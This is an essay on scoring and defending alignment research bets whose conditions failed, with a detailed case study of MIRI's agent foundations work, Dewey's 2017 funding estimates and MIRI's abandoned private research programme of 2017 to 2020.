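A bystander who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the critic a 57.6% chance. The failure is weak evidence about *p*, so a defender who says it is no evidence at all is wrong. It is also stronger evidence than the failure of a whole agenda, which moved the bystander only to 50.3% in the earlier example. Supporters and critics can therefore learn more by stating *p* and *q* separately than by stating only their product.

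If the condition had come about, it would have favoured the supporter by 0.30 / 0.05, or 6 to 1, so one success would cancel out about six failures. This gives some protection to people who back unusual possibilities, because a critic who gives 5% to every strange idea will score well most of the time but lose a lot when one succeeds. Tournament organisers have a related worry about easy questions. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, adjusted scores for difficulty, because a nearly perfect score is unimpressive on a question where everybody else also has one. They also left out forecasters who had answered fewer than ten questions, which would have excluded the founder of an alignment agenda.

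### Ten failures or one

A funder, or the field as a whole, has a record of many bets. Suppose ten agendas each depended on a different condition, and none of the conditions came about. If the conditions were independent and each had a 30% chance, the probability of ten failures was 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If each had a 10% chance, it was 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Ten failures are therefore about 12 times as likely under the lower estimate, and a funder who had believed the 30% figures should start to distrust whoever supplied them.

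The calculation depends heavily on the ten agendas having failed independently. If a single event caused all ten failures, they count as one, and the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1.

| What happened | Probability at 30% each | Probability at 10% each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bets failed independently | 2.8% | 35% | 12 to 1 |
| Three separate events sank all ten | 34% | 73% | 2.1 to 1 |
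| One event sank all ten | 70% | 90% | 1.3 to 1 |

The rise of language models was an event of this kind. Teams preparing for AI made of logical rules, for agents that learn everything by trial and error in simulated worlds, or for scanned human brains would all have lost ground when companies got broad abilities out of networks trained on huge amounts of text. A critic who lists ten such agendas and says that alignment researchers were wrong ten times is counting the same surprise repeatedly, so the agendas' joint record is weaker evidence against their founders than it looks.

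But supporters who use this argument also have to accept that it counts against the portfolio. With ten independent bets at 30% each, the chance that at least one condition holds is 97%. If one event can rule out all ten, that chance may be as low as 30%. A funder who paid for ten agendas to be safe whichever way AI developed, and who now says that language models ruled out all ten conditions, is admitting that the portfolio was much less diverse than it seemed. The estimate for each agenda may have been fine, but the funder was wrong to treat the bets as independent.

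An agenda that stalled before language models arrived does not belong in the group, and a fair evaluator would count its failure separately.

### Probabilities that add up to 150%

Critics can find some mistakes without waiting for any outcome. Imagine five agendas, each built for a different kind of first advanced AI, based on logical rules, neural networks, simulated evolution, a scanned brain, or something not yet invented. The supporters of each agenda give their condition a 30% chance. At most one condition can be true, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 150%.

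A funder who believed all five could accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. At those odds, 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the AI turns out to be a scanned brain, and for a similar ticket on each of the other four. The funder would pay $1.50 for five tickets that together pay at most $1.

The check doesn't show which of the five is wrong. It doesn't even show that any team's own estimates are inconsistent, because each team could give its own condition 30% and split the remaining 70% among the others. People usually join the agenda whose condition they find most likely, so we should expect each team's estimate for its own condition to be somewhat inflated. But a funder or sympathetic onlooker is inconsistent if they accept every team's estimate and call all five bets reasonable on that basis. If they have no reason to prefer one team's judgment, their average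 estimate for the five conditions should be no higher than 20%.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tetlock recommended checks like this for risks so unlikely that nobody can wait to see how often they occur. His example was somebody who thinks they are more likely to die in a car accident than to die of any cause. We can tell these probabilities are wrong without knowing the correct ones. Passing the check proves little, since five estimates of 20% are consistent but may all be badly off. The check also applies only to conditions that exclude each other. "Advanced AI will not be a neural network" and "advanced AI will arrive after 2040" can both be true, so two teams can give them 60% each without contradiction.

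### What happens to the forecast of success

The scores so far concern *p*, but supporters usually care about *q*, the chance that the agenda would have worked if its condition had held. Forecasters normally void a conditional forecast when the condition fails. In a prediction market, for example, traders who bet on what would follow from an event get their money back if the event does not happen.

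Voiding a forecast when its condition fails is better than counting the failed condition as a failure of the agenda, even if it may look lenient, because the alternative penalizes honest answers. Suppose a researcher believes that the condition has a 30% chance of being met (*p*) and that the agenda has a 50% chance of succeeding if it is (*q*). If the evaluator counted failed conditions as failures, she would expect a success only 15% of the time, so her best answer to the question about *q* would be 15%. If the evaluator voids the forecast when the condition fails, her best answer is the 50% she believes.

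Voiding the bet when its condition fails weakens the penalty for exaggeration, though. Somebody who privately thinks *q* is 5% but announces 50% adds about 0.20 to their expected Brier penalty if the condition is certain to hold, but only about 0.01 if the condition has a 5% chance. The less likely the condition, the less people risk by exaggerating what the agenda would do if it held, and they risk nothing once the condition has failed.

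Epidemiologists and climate scientists have a version of this problem, because they often publish projections for several scenarios and then see none of the scenarios happen. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) separates two reasons a projection can miss, which are that the model may be wrong or the world may not have followed the scenario. The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospital admissions if 80% of people get a vaccine. Only 60% get it, and there are 1,000 admissions. The projection matches the outcome, but if 80% had been vaccinated there would have been 600 admissions, so the model was off by 400.

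One of Howerton and Lessler's remedies is to score only the projections whose scenarios came close to what happened. This is simple, but somebody has to decide what counts as close, and the score may not apply to the other scenarios. They recommend it only when nothing better is possible. Their better methods use variation between places. If vaccination rates differed across the 50 US states, a statistician can use the states with high rates to estimate what would have happened elsewhere with similar rates. Another option is to rerun the model with each state's true rate and see how the model's errors change as the rate rises.

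Alignment researchers do not have 50 worlds in which AI developed differently, so they mostly cannot use the better methods. Rerunning the model also requires people who can say honestly what they would have projected using only what they knew at the time. Fischhoff's students could not do this for a war in Nepal, and the supporters of an agenda have much more at stake.

A better option is to split *q*, when the agenda starts, into the chance that the researchers get the results they are planning and the chance that those results would be useful if the condition held. A *q* of 5% might be a 25% chance of solving the mathematical problem times a 20% chance that the solution matters. Only the 20% depends on the condition, which may never come about. The researchers can set a deadline for the 25%, and anybody can score it whatever happens to neural networks.

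### Worlds that can run twice

IARPA tried to test whether people can accurately judge what would have happened under different conditions. Its programme, described in IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, grew out of the reviews that intelligence agencies hold after a failure. Reviewers may conclude that analysts would have avoided the mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions, but IARPA noted that hardly anyone had measured how often such counterfactual claims are accurate. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the planned start.

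Since nobody can rerun real history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. Tetlock, who took part as a researcher, described one of them in the 80,000 Hours interview. Artificial players competed in Civilization V, a strategy game in which rival civilisations grow, trade and go to war over several hundred turns. Forecasters read a "world report" with the full history of the game, then judged what would have happened if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organisers knew the answers and could tell the forecasters how they had done.

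The rules kept forecasters about as ignorant as real analysts by barring them from looking at the artificial players' code, using machine learning or rerunning the game themselves. Tetlock thought the game resembled the real world in having many interacting causes, irreversible moves and some randomness.

His early impression was that some people who knew the game very well did not forecast accurately, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with a few simple statistical rules. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (2021), which Tetlock co-wrote for War on the Rocks, reports that research in simulated worlds reinforced an earlier finding that the best forecasters are well calibrated. Neither the article nor IARPA's summary of the programme gives figures for this, so it is hard to say how good the forecasters were.

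*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) measures how well AI forecasters do at predicting events in Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. A language model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To score a what-if question, the researchers copy the saved game, make a change, such as giving a civilisation 500 extra gold, and let the altered copy play on.

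Lee and colleagues compared nine models, none of them among today's strongest. On ordinary questions about the unaltered game, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. In a small test of conditional questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the plain version and 0.165 with an added condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a real switch of government to a republic, it scored 0.360. The researchers call these tests demonstrations, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the results don't support confidence about what would have happened in a different world.

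It is unclear how much of this carries over to alignment research. Tetlock called the step from Civilization V to the real world "the really big question". Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.43) between scores in their game and scores on real events, which suggests that some of the skill is general. But a game has fixed rules, and its programmers can run it again. Nobody has a simulator that could show whether a dozen mathematicians would have solved a problem that mattered if neural networks had stalled in 2012.

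The finding about expert players may be the most useful one. If it holds outside games, inside knowledge of an agenda does not make someone a good judge of what it would have achieved, so a funder should look at that person's record on questions with known answers.

When the answer is unknown, evaluators can still check whether independent people agree. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments when a topic resists objective scoring. Two panels could each estimate the *q* of a failed agenda and earn points for predicting the other's estimate. A supporter who says 50% when both panels say 2% would at least have to explain the difference. The panels may still agree because they share a mistake, which is a serious risk in a field as small as alignment, where most of the qualified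 judges know each other.

Grading *p* is easier, but someone must have written down an estimate before the outcome. Alignment researchers have recorded few such estimates, though in 2017 one funder published some of its own probabilities about MIRI's research.

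## MIRI's agent foundations and the estimate a funder published in 2017

The funder was Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants to the foundation Good Ventures. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a long post in 2017 on whether MIRI's agent foundations research deserved more money. Agent foundations is a good case for testing the ex ante defence because Dewey attached probabilities to his main claims years before large language models became the leading kind of AI.

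### What MIRI was trying to solve

Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* listed the main topics in agent foundations. MIRI made real progress on one of them, logical uncertainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method called logical induction, which treats the probabilities of unproved mathematical statements as prices in a betting market. The traders are computer programs, and the method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed sum. This solves the problem in principle, but the method is far too slow for practical use.

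Another topic was decision theory, especially for agents that face copies of themselves. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets $3. Each copy gets $1 more by refusing, whatever the other does, so under a standard theory each should refuse. But identical programs make identical choices, so both refuse and get $1 each, when both could have cooperated and got $2 each. MIRI's researchers looked for a theory that gets such cases right.

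The third topic was how a machine should reason about a successor more capable than itself. The machine cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. If the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe, the first machine could trust it by assuming that whatever it proves is true. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a mathematical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. If both machines use the same system, and that system contains this assumption for every statement, it can prove every statement, including false ones. MIRI wanted a form of trust that avoids this problem.

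*MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) explains how MIRI chose such problems. Its researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". They imagined a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal was to make as much diamond as possible. Programmers already knew how a computer with unlimited power could maximise a score that it receives from outside. In a theoretical design called AIXI, the computer tries every possible program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from, keeps those that fit, and chooses the actions that they predict will score best. But the amount of diamond is not a score received from outside, so the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep track of them after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write a program that does this, for a computer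 of any size.

MIRI compared its work to Claude Shannon's. In 1950 Shannon explained how a program could play perfect chess if it had enough computing power, and more than four decades later the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue's designers used concepts that came from understanding Shannon's ideal program, though Deep Blue did not search the whole game as that program would. MIRI hoped to supply similar concepts for safe AI, and said its results should help with AI systems "regardless of their architecture".

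### Dewey's four numbers

MIRI called the core of agent foundations "highly reliable agent design". In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) accepted much of the case for this research. He agreed that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic, that people might be unable to intervene afterwards, and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. But he doubted that MIRI's research would lead to something AI developers could use.

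| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The work will apply to early advanced AI systems | "25%?" |
| Mature work would help significantly if people did little other alignment research | About 20% |
| Mature work would help significantly, allowing for other alignment research | About 10% |
| Other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, looks more promising | "75%?" |

The question marks are his. He also warned that parts of the post would very likely turn out to be mistaken, and said he was publishing it so others could respond to a clear snapshot of his beliefs.

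Dewey's 10% covers only one part of *q*, the chance that the results would be useful if the research "reached a high level of maturity". He gave no probability for the other part, that the research would get that far. If MIRI had, for illustration, a 20% chance of getting there, the agenda's overall chance of helping significantly would have been 2%.

Most of his doubt was about whether the work would apply. Assuming it could help only where it applied, his first two numbers imply an 80% chance (20 / 25) that applicable work would help significantly. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to explain, predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest precedent. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him it inspired them, but he thought this was much weaker than what MIRI was promising. He also suspected that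 any practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of ideal reasoning and still learn nothing about how the network fails.

His other reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and their reviews were mostly unfavourable. Dewey gave even more weight to his own technical advisers. He considered whether MIRI's style put outsiders off, because he believed its decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But some philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely thought highly of it, and he had no equivalent endorsement from AI researchers.

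He preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought such a system could be safe without understanding people perfectly, since even a vague understanding is enough to know that they do not want to be killed. One commenter worried that the approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were concrete, with some already in code, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems.

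Dewey wrote that he would be very surprised if this kind of learning did not apply to early advanced AI. He was right, since AI companies now train language models on human writing and on people's ratings of their answers. No one yet knows whether such training will keep much more powerful systems safe.

He still supported some funding for MIRI. Hardly anyone else was doing the work, so a grant could make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. He respected MIRI's researchers and thought it would be wrong to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. But he expected the work to attract fewer new people to the field than other safety research would. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

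This is good evidence for the ex ante defence, because it comes from a sceptic who did not know how the research would turn out. It supports the claim that one small team should do this research, but not the larger claim that agent foundations should have been the field's main effort, which Dewey considered and rejected.

### The part of the estimate nobody could test

Dewey said he would raise his estimate if people managed to use MIRI's results, or similar theories, to understand or repair existing AI systems, and that this was the evidence most likely to change his mind. But he added that much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the systems of 2017. For that case, he wrote, "I don't know how to gain much evidence".

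Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose he gave a 30% chance to advanced AI being very different from the systems of the day, and thought MIRI's work had a 50% chance of applying if so. Suppose he gave it a 14% chance of applying if advanced AI was similar. His overall estimate would be

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.25.

If researchers spent years trying to apply MIRI's results to existing systems and failed every time, he might lower the 14% to 2%. His overall estimate would fall only to about 16%, because the failures wouldn't be evidence about the unfamiliar kind of AI. If he then learned that advanced AI will be similar to existing systems, the estimate would drop to 2%. But the 50% figure would still be untested, and a supporter could keep citing it indefinitely.

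Dewey, who was not a supporter, described the untestable part of the agenda while it was still running, whereas critics usually accuse a defender of retreating to an untestable claim after the agenda has failed. His description was honest and warned funders that the usual evidence would not settle the matter. Funders could have asked MIRI to build a small, weak AI of the unfamiliar kind and show that the theory helped make it safer. This evidence would have been imperfect, since a toy system may not behave like a powerful one, but it would have been better than waiting to see which kind of AI arrived.

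We can roughly score the first of his numbers today. The leading systems are large neural networks, and nobody explains them with MIRI's formal theories. If we count that as a "no", his 25% gets a Brier penalty of 0.06, compared with 0.56 for a forecast of 75%. We can't score the 20% and the 10%, because the research never reached maturity.

A LessWrong commenter says three assumptions behind the older research do not hold for language models. Researchers assumed they could separate how a system makes decisions from what it knows about the world, that the decision-making part would be short enough for people to understand, and that it would approach an ideal theory as systems became more powerful. The first two clearly fail for current models, where knowledge and decision-making are spread through the same network. The third is less settled because it concerns systems that may be much more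 powerful than today's.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI, answered in the comments under Dewey's post. He called the post's account of MIRI's reasons a decent summary but wanted to change the emphasis. He was worried about early design choices that seem minor but make a system very hard to align later, and did not think that any small flaw in an AI would cause a catastrophe. He compared such choices to the decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

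Soares also thought AIXI was a poor precedent. It combined ideas that AI researchers were already using, so he was not surprised that the combination added little. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with probability theory, which helps people design and understand many AI systems even though no system reasons perfectly. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful.

When Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent, MIRI's side answered that there usually isn't a simple link between one open problem and one failure. MIRI expected its work to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures at once, by giving people a better general understanding of AI.

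This may well be how basic research works, since nobody could have listed the uses of probability theory in advance. But it makes the agenda harder to judge, because if no particular failure depends on a particular theorem, no system's failure counts against the theory. The comparison with probability theory is more useful to a critic, who can check whether researchers use the work in a similar way. Machine-learning researchers use probability theory every day, and ten years after logical induction appeared, they do not use logical induction in anything like the same way.

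### Two defences that conflict

Defenders of the agenda can explain its small practical results by saying that MIRI was preparing for a different kind of AI, so its work lost its value when neural networks became dominant. MIRI's research overview, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, supports this explanation by describing a focus on AI that people can make transparent, "e.g., precisely specified decision algorithms, not genetic algorithms". But MIRI was not necessarily betting on traditional rule-based AI. A commenter under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* pointed out that Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that such systems would not become generally intelligent "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon".

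Defenders can also say that the work never depended on how AI would be built. MIRI's official position in 2015 was that its results would be useful whatever the design.

A defender cannot claim both that the results were supposed to help with any AI and that they have not helped because neural networks succeeded. That excuse is available only if the results needed a different kind of AI, in which case MIRI's promise in 2015 was wrong. The defender then also has to say how likely that other kind of AI was and why preparing for it deserved the money.

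Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux" for MIRI's view, meaning that MIRI's conclusion did not depend on it. The conclusion he meant was that very powerful AI would be extremely dangerous, which can be true of any design. He allowed that the design matters "insofar as some particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible at all". That exception covers agent foundations, whose whole purpose was to make alignment possible, so his comment does not settle the matter in favour of the second defence.

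A careful defender can reconcile the two positions. Perhaps MIRI's results were general in the way that probability theory is, but only people who decide how their machine reasons could have used them. The bet then depended on AI developers deliberately designing their systems' reasoning. That condition failed, because developers train networks without knowing in detail how they will reason. Defenders did not invent the condition afterwards, since MIRI wrote in 2015 that any highly reliable AI would probably need some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency". This is the best version of the defence, but such results are much more limited than ones that work for AI systems "regardless of their architecture", which a donor in 2015 could reasonably have expected.

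MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which was to take up about half of the research team's time. This was a sensible hedge and counts in MIRI's favour. It also suggests that MIRI's researchers saw important problems with learning systems that the general theory in their original agenda would not solve by itself.

Garrabrant has denied that MIRI's older work was meant for machines that reason by formal proof. He says MIRI studied such machines because they were the ones it could prove things about, and hoped to learn about agents in general. Physicists use the same respectable method when they study frictionless planes, but MIRI's researchers, unlike physicists, rarely had a real system to check their results against.

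### Four ways the work was meant to help

Supporters gave several reasons for the research, each of which would fail in a different way, and this is part of the trouble. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected four of these reasons and noted that people often switched between them or left it unclear which they meant.

The most modest claim is incidental utility, meaning that people learn something useful about AI safety from the research. For example, Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory for many years, argued that it helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might go wrong. This claim is almost impossible to falsify because a single useful insight makes it true, but for the same reason it can't show that the work was a better use of money than anything else. The research could still do net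 harm if it helped people build dangerous AI faster, and Rice and Manheim report that Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

MIRI's staff more often spoke of deconfusion. In their view, people are too confused about what an agent is to align a powerful one, much as nobody could have planned a trip to the Moon before calculus was invented. Aligning a very powerful AI without this research would refute the claim that alignment is hopeless without it, although that evidence might come too late to help a funder. The claim that the research is making people less confused is harder to check, since researchers can sincerely feel less confused while making no progress. A fairer test is whether outsiders can now solve problems that they could not state before. Logical induction passes this test for one problem in mathematics and philosophy, but nobody has produced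 a result that passes it for the safety of an actual AI system.

The other two cases require a theory precise enough to support further layers of reasoning, as theories in physics do. Precise specification is the hope that such a theory would let people build at least one safe, highly capable AI from the ground up. Prediction is the hope that it would let them understand any AI, including one built by methods they do not understand. Rice and Manheim compare this to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic.

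The prediction case is easier to refute than the hope for precise specification. A single AI that it cannot explain would refute a theory meant to work for every AI, and today's language models would be an obvious place to start. But no number of failed attempts can prove that a safe design does not exist. The hope for precise specification can fail only by missing a deadline, and the natural deadline is when somebody else builds very powerful AI by another method. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the prediction case, though they thought Dewey and other critics might have been attacking it. MIRI had therefore apparently never adopted the most testable version of the agenda.

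They may be too quick to suggest that Dewey misread MIRI, since Soares accepted his summary as decent. Most of Dewey's objections also apply to precise specification. Even a correct theory would fail to produce a safe design if it required too many resources to use in a practical AI.

*Modeling versus Implementation*, a 2025 LessWrong post, says MIRI intended to build transparent agents based on an ideal theory of decisions. David Manheim replied that this was wrong, and compared MIRI's researchers to a high-school physics student who hopes to build rockets one day but knows there is a lot to learn first. He said they gave up the work largely because they were becoming less confused so slowly that they no longer expected to finish before systems based on language models became powerful.

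If Manheim is right, the main explanation is that MIRI ran out of time, and neural networks matter mostly because they shortened the time available. This is easier to check than a claim about what would have happened with a different kind of AI, because critics can look at how quickly the researchers were solving their own problems before language models arrived. The slow progress Manheim describes then counts against the agenda, unless its supporters can show that they had always expected it to take several more decades.

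### Whether the research drifted

Lakatos's problem-shift test is whether a programme has left its original problem for less interesting ones of its own making. It is easy to argue that MIRI's agent foundations work has. As far as Garrabrant remembers, *Embedded Agency*, a well-known summary of MIRI's research problems, did not mention AI until an editor worked on it. An early contributor, whose idea led to the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs, wrote in 2026 that he saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AI now being developed. He called agent foundations an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and said he would let others decide whether it deserved money.

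But the absence of the word "AI" is weak evidence, because MIRI had said from the start that it wanted results about agents of any kind. Garrabrant says the group concentrated in 2014 on how agents reason about themselves. It then moved to how an agent can be part of the world it is thinking about, and later to abstraction, or how a small mental model can represent a much larger world. Abstraction is close to the diamond problem of 2015, where a computer has to find carbon atoms in its own model of the world, so on this evidence the researchers moved back towards their original problem.

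The agenda therefore does not look like a clear case of drift. It has a weaker answer to the simpler question of how a given result would help make a machine do what people intend. That answer, "in a gestalt way", would fit almost any theorem about reasoning.

Garrabrant has also estimated how much MIRI's slow progress should count. In a discussion with John Wentworth, another agent foundations researcher, he said Wentworth should find it at least as discouraging as if people had done exactly what Wentworth was doing for half as long and failed. He estimated that MIRI had averaged about four public-facing researchers in the area over the previous decade, which makes roughly 40 researcher-years, or 20 after his discount. Wentworth had argued earlier that MIRI's slow progress was not strong evidence of difficulty, because MIRI had not been aiming directly at a general theory of agents, but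 he agreed with Garrabrant's discounted figure. Twenty researcher-years without a usable result is some evidence that the problem is very hard, but it is a small effort compared with what companies spend on neural networks.

### Ngo's retrospective and its critics

Richard Ngo made the most ambitious recent defence of agent foundations in an August 2026 retrospective on the alignment field. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety but now works on it. He argues that alignment research once looked for deep scientific concepts, then largely gave this up for engineering, prestige and influence. He considers agent foundations the only part that still consistently aims at such concepts, and the only part he would promote without reservation.

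Ngo blames Open Philanthropy for some of this. By his figures, in 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $30 million to OpenAI. He thinks Dewey let people who did not yet take the risks of AI seriously decide which research was good. This is partly unfair, because although Dewey cited the lack of support among AI researchers, he relied most on advisers he thought understood why alignment mattered. Ngo also doesn't mention Dewey's estimates of whether the research would apply, which were a separate reason for limiting the grant.

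Several readers objected to Ngo's enthusiasm. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory as neat as those in physics without absurd simplifications. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about physics before Newton and about life before Darwin. He is right that a subject can look messy until somebody understands it. But people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the subjects that looked messy and turned out to be. Ngo accepts that some fields stay messy. His examples are a reason to try, but a funder can't use them to decide how many years of failure should be enough to stop.

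Another reader said that events had vindicated Christiano and Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic), who had expected advanced AI to come from methods like those already in use. Ngo replied that this view was both a prediction about AI and a research strategy, and that the prediction can be right without the strategy being good. His point is fair, and it applies to MIRI's rivals as well as to MIRI. The success of neural networks shows that the rivals were preparing for the right kind of AI, but not that their methods will make it safe.

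Wei Dai thought Ngo was too kind to MIRI. He recalled that around 2013 MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and possibly only one philosopher, and argued that more funding in 2016 would have gone towards that plan. His evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016 was fairly weak, resting on the lack of a clear retraction and a former employee's account. Ngo replied that the plan would in any case have failed without doing harm, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and a team stuck on the mathematics would never have built a dangerous AI.

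This adds to the ex ante defence, which usually counts only the money and time that a failed agenda used. Ngo believes that much of the more practical alignment research helped companies build powerful AI sooner. If so, the return on the alternative, *R*, was lower than it looks and may even have been negative, which makes MIRI's theorems a better use of money by comparison. But the theorems were harmless partly because they failed. A successful theory of how agents should reason might also have helped people build more capable AI, which was Dai's worry about decision theory. A supporter who credits the agenda with doing no harm should include that risk when estimating what its success would have been worth.

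Outsiders can read the agent foundations papers and argue about them, but MIRI kept a later research programme mostly private, which makes it much harder to judge.

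## MIRI's unpublished research programme of 2017 to 2020

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research that became its main focus for about three years. Nate Soares (2018) described it in a November post, *2018 Update*, where he also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private from then on.

The main aim was to find a new foundation for optimization, the process by which a computer searches for whatever scores best on some measure. Developers train neural networks with gradient descent, repeatedly measuring the network's error and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce it. The network improves without anyone deciding how it should work inside. MIRI wanted a method that could be applied just as broadly but produced systems people could understand and direct. Its researchers also ran software experiments on alignment problems and wrote much of their code in the programming language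 Haskell. Soares gave few other technical details and said that MIRI would not release more anytime soon.

Nate Soares acknowledged that the evidence of progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations, and he guessed that most outsiders would find the work of no practical interest. But he also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually provide a way to attack every basic alignment problem. He added that MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", but he did not list any of the feats.

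The remark about feats is the most useful for judging the bet. If MIRI knew which feats would indicate progress, it also had some idea of what a lack of progress would look like and could have written that down in 2018.

### From steady progress to "largely failed"

MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal quoted Soares as saying that progress that year had been steady but slower than expected (MIRI, 2019). He said he felt less confused each week than the week before. His example of the kind of thing that gave him this feeling was noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but expected some "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

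A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

Soares's feeling that he understood more every week was a poor guide to how the project was going, though he may well have understood more. In December 2019 he still expected exciting results, and by December 2020 he had mostly given up on the project.

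MIRI's published budgets give only an upper limit on the programme's cost, because they also cover agent foundations and other work. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019. A footnote in *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* puts its highest annual spending between 2019 and 2024 at $7.7 million, in 2020, when the team was at its largest. Some of that money went on moving staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. The programme therefore cost at most about $13.7 million over its last two years. MIRI had not run out of money when the programme stopped, since donors had given it more than $6 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

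Soares said MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly. Alignment research has to be ready before very powerful AI arrives, and he thought that a team moving too slowly to meet that deadline should switch to something with a real chance of meeting it. If powerful AI is 15 years away and a programme needs 40 years at its current pace, the team should stop even if the theory is sound and everyone learns something new each month.

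Limited time is a good answer to Feyerabend's question, "why not wait a little longer?" In most of science, somebody can revive an unpopular theory a century later, whereas an alignment team that waits uses up years that another plan may need. But the answer depends on how much time is left and how much the research requires, and MIRI published neither estimate when it started the programme.

Soares could not say why the project had failed, but he named three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. This is Duhem's problem again, and a funder would draw a different lesson from each cause. If the team made mistakes, another team might succeed with the same ideas. If the subject is too hard, similar projects deserve less money. If the theory was flawed, MIRI's judgment of promising ideas deserves less trust.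 Outsiders can't investigate which cause was responsible because they have never seen the work.

Soares and others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory but stopped spending most of their time on it, which fits Laudan's distinction between what a scientist believes and what they should work on. Soares did not say that the project would have succeeded if AI had developed differently.

### Whether it was the right bet

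The ex ante defence came five years later, in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. A commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, and then asked which failures had been justifiable given what MIRI knew at the time. Answering the second question, Duncan Sabien called the research push "absolutely the right bet". He described it as an ambitious project, with many people working on a speculative idea that "had a shot at being amazing". He also said that when people at MIRI tell each other that something has a certain chance of working, they "seem to be actually pretty calibrated".

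Sabien dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but MIRI (2024), in a history of its own strategy, gives 2017 to 2020 as the years when the new research was its primary focus, and mentions only smaller-scale support for it in 2021 and 2022. That history includes no other large push, so he was probably talking about this programme or its final phase.

MIRI mostly met Lakatos's standard of honesty. It chose to stop the programme while it still had money and people. It told donors about the slow progress while asking them for $1 million, when it had a reason to keep quiet. The following winter it held no formal fundraiser, saying that it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

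MIRI's forecasts were worse. Nobody expected the research to die soon, but about two years later it was no longer MIRI's main effort. "Soon" is vague, so a defender could say two years is not soon, but in December 2019 MIRI was still planning to expand the team through 2021. Soares expected exciting results "reasonably soon", but they had not arrived a year later. Both forecasts were too optimistic. Two errors are too few to show a habit, but these are the only public forecasts about the programme's progress that anyone can compare with what happened, and they don't suggest good calibration.

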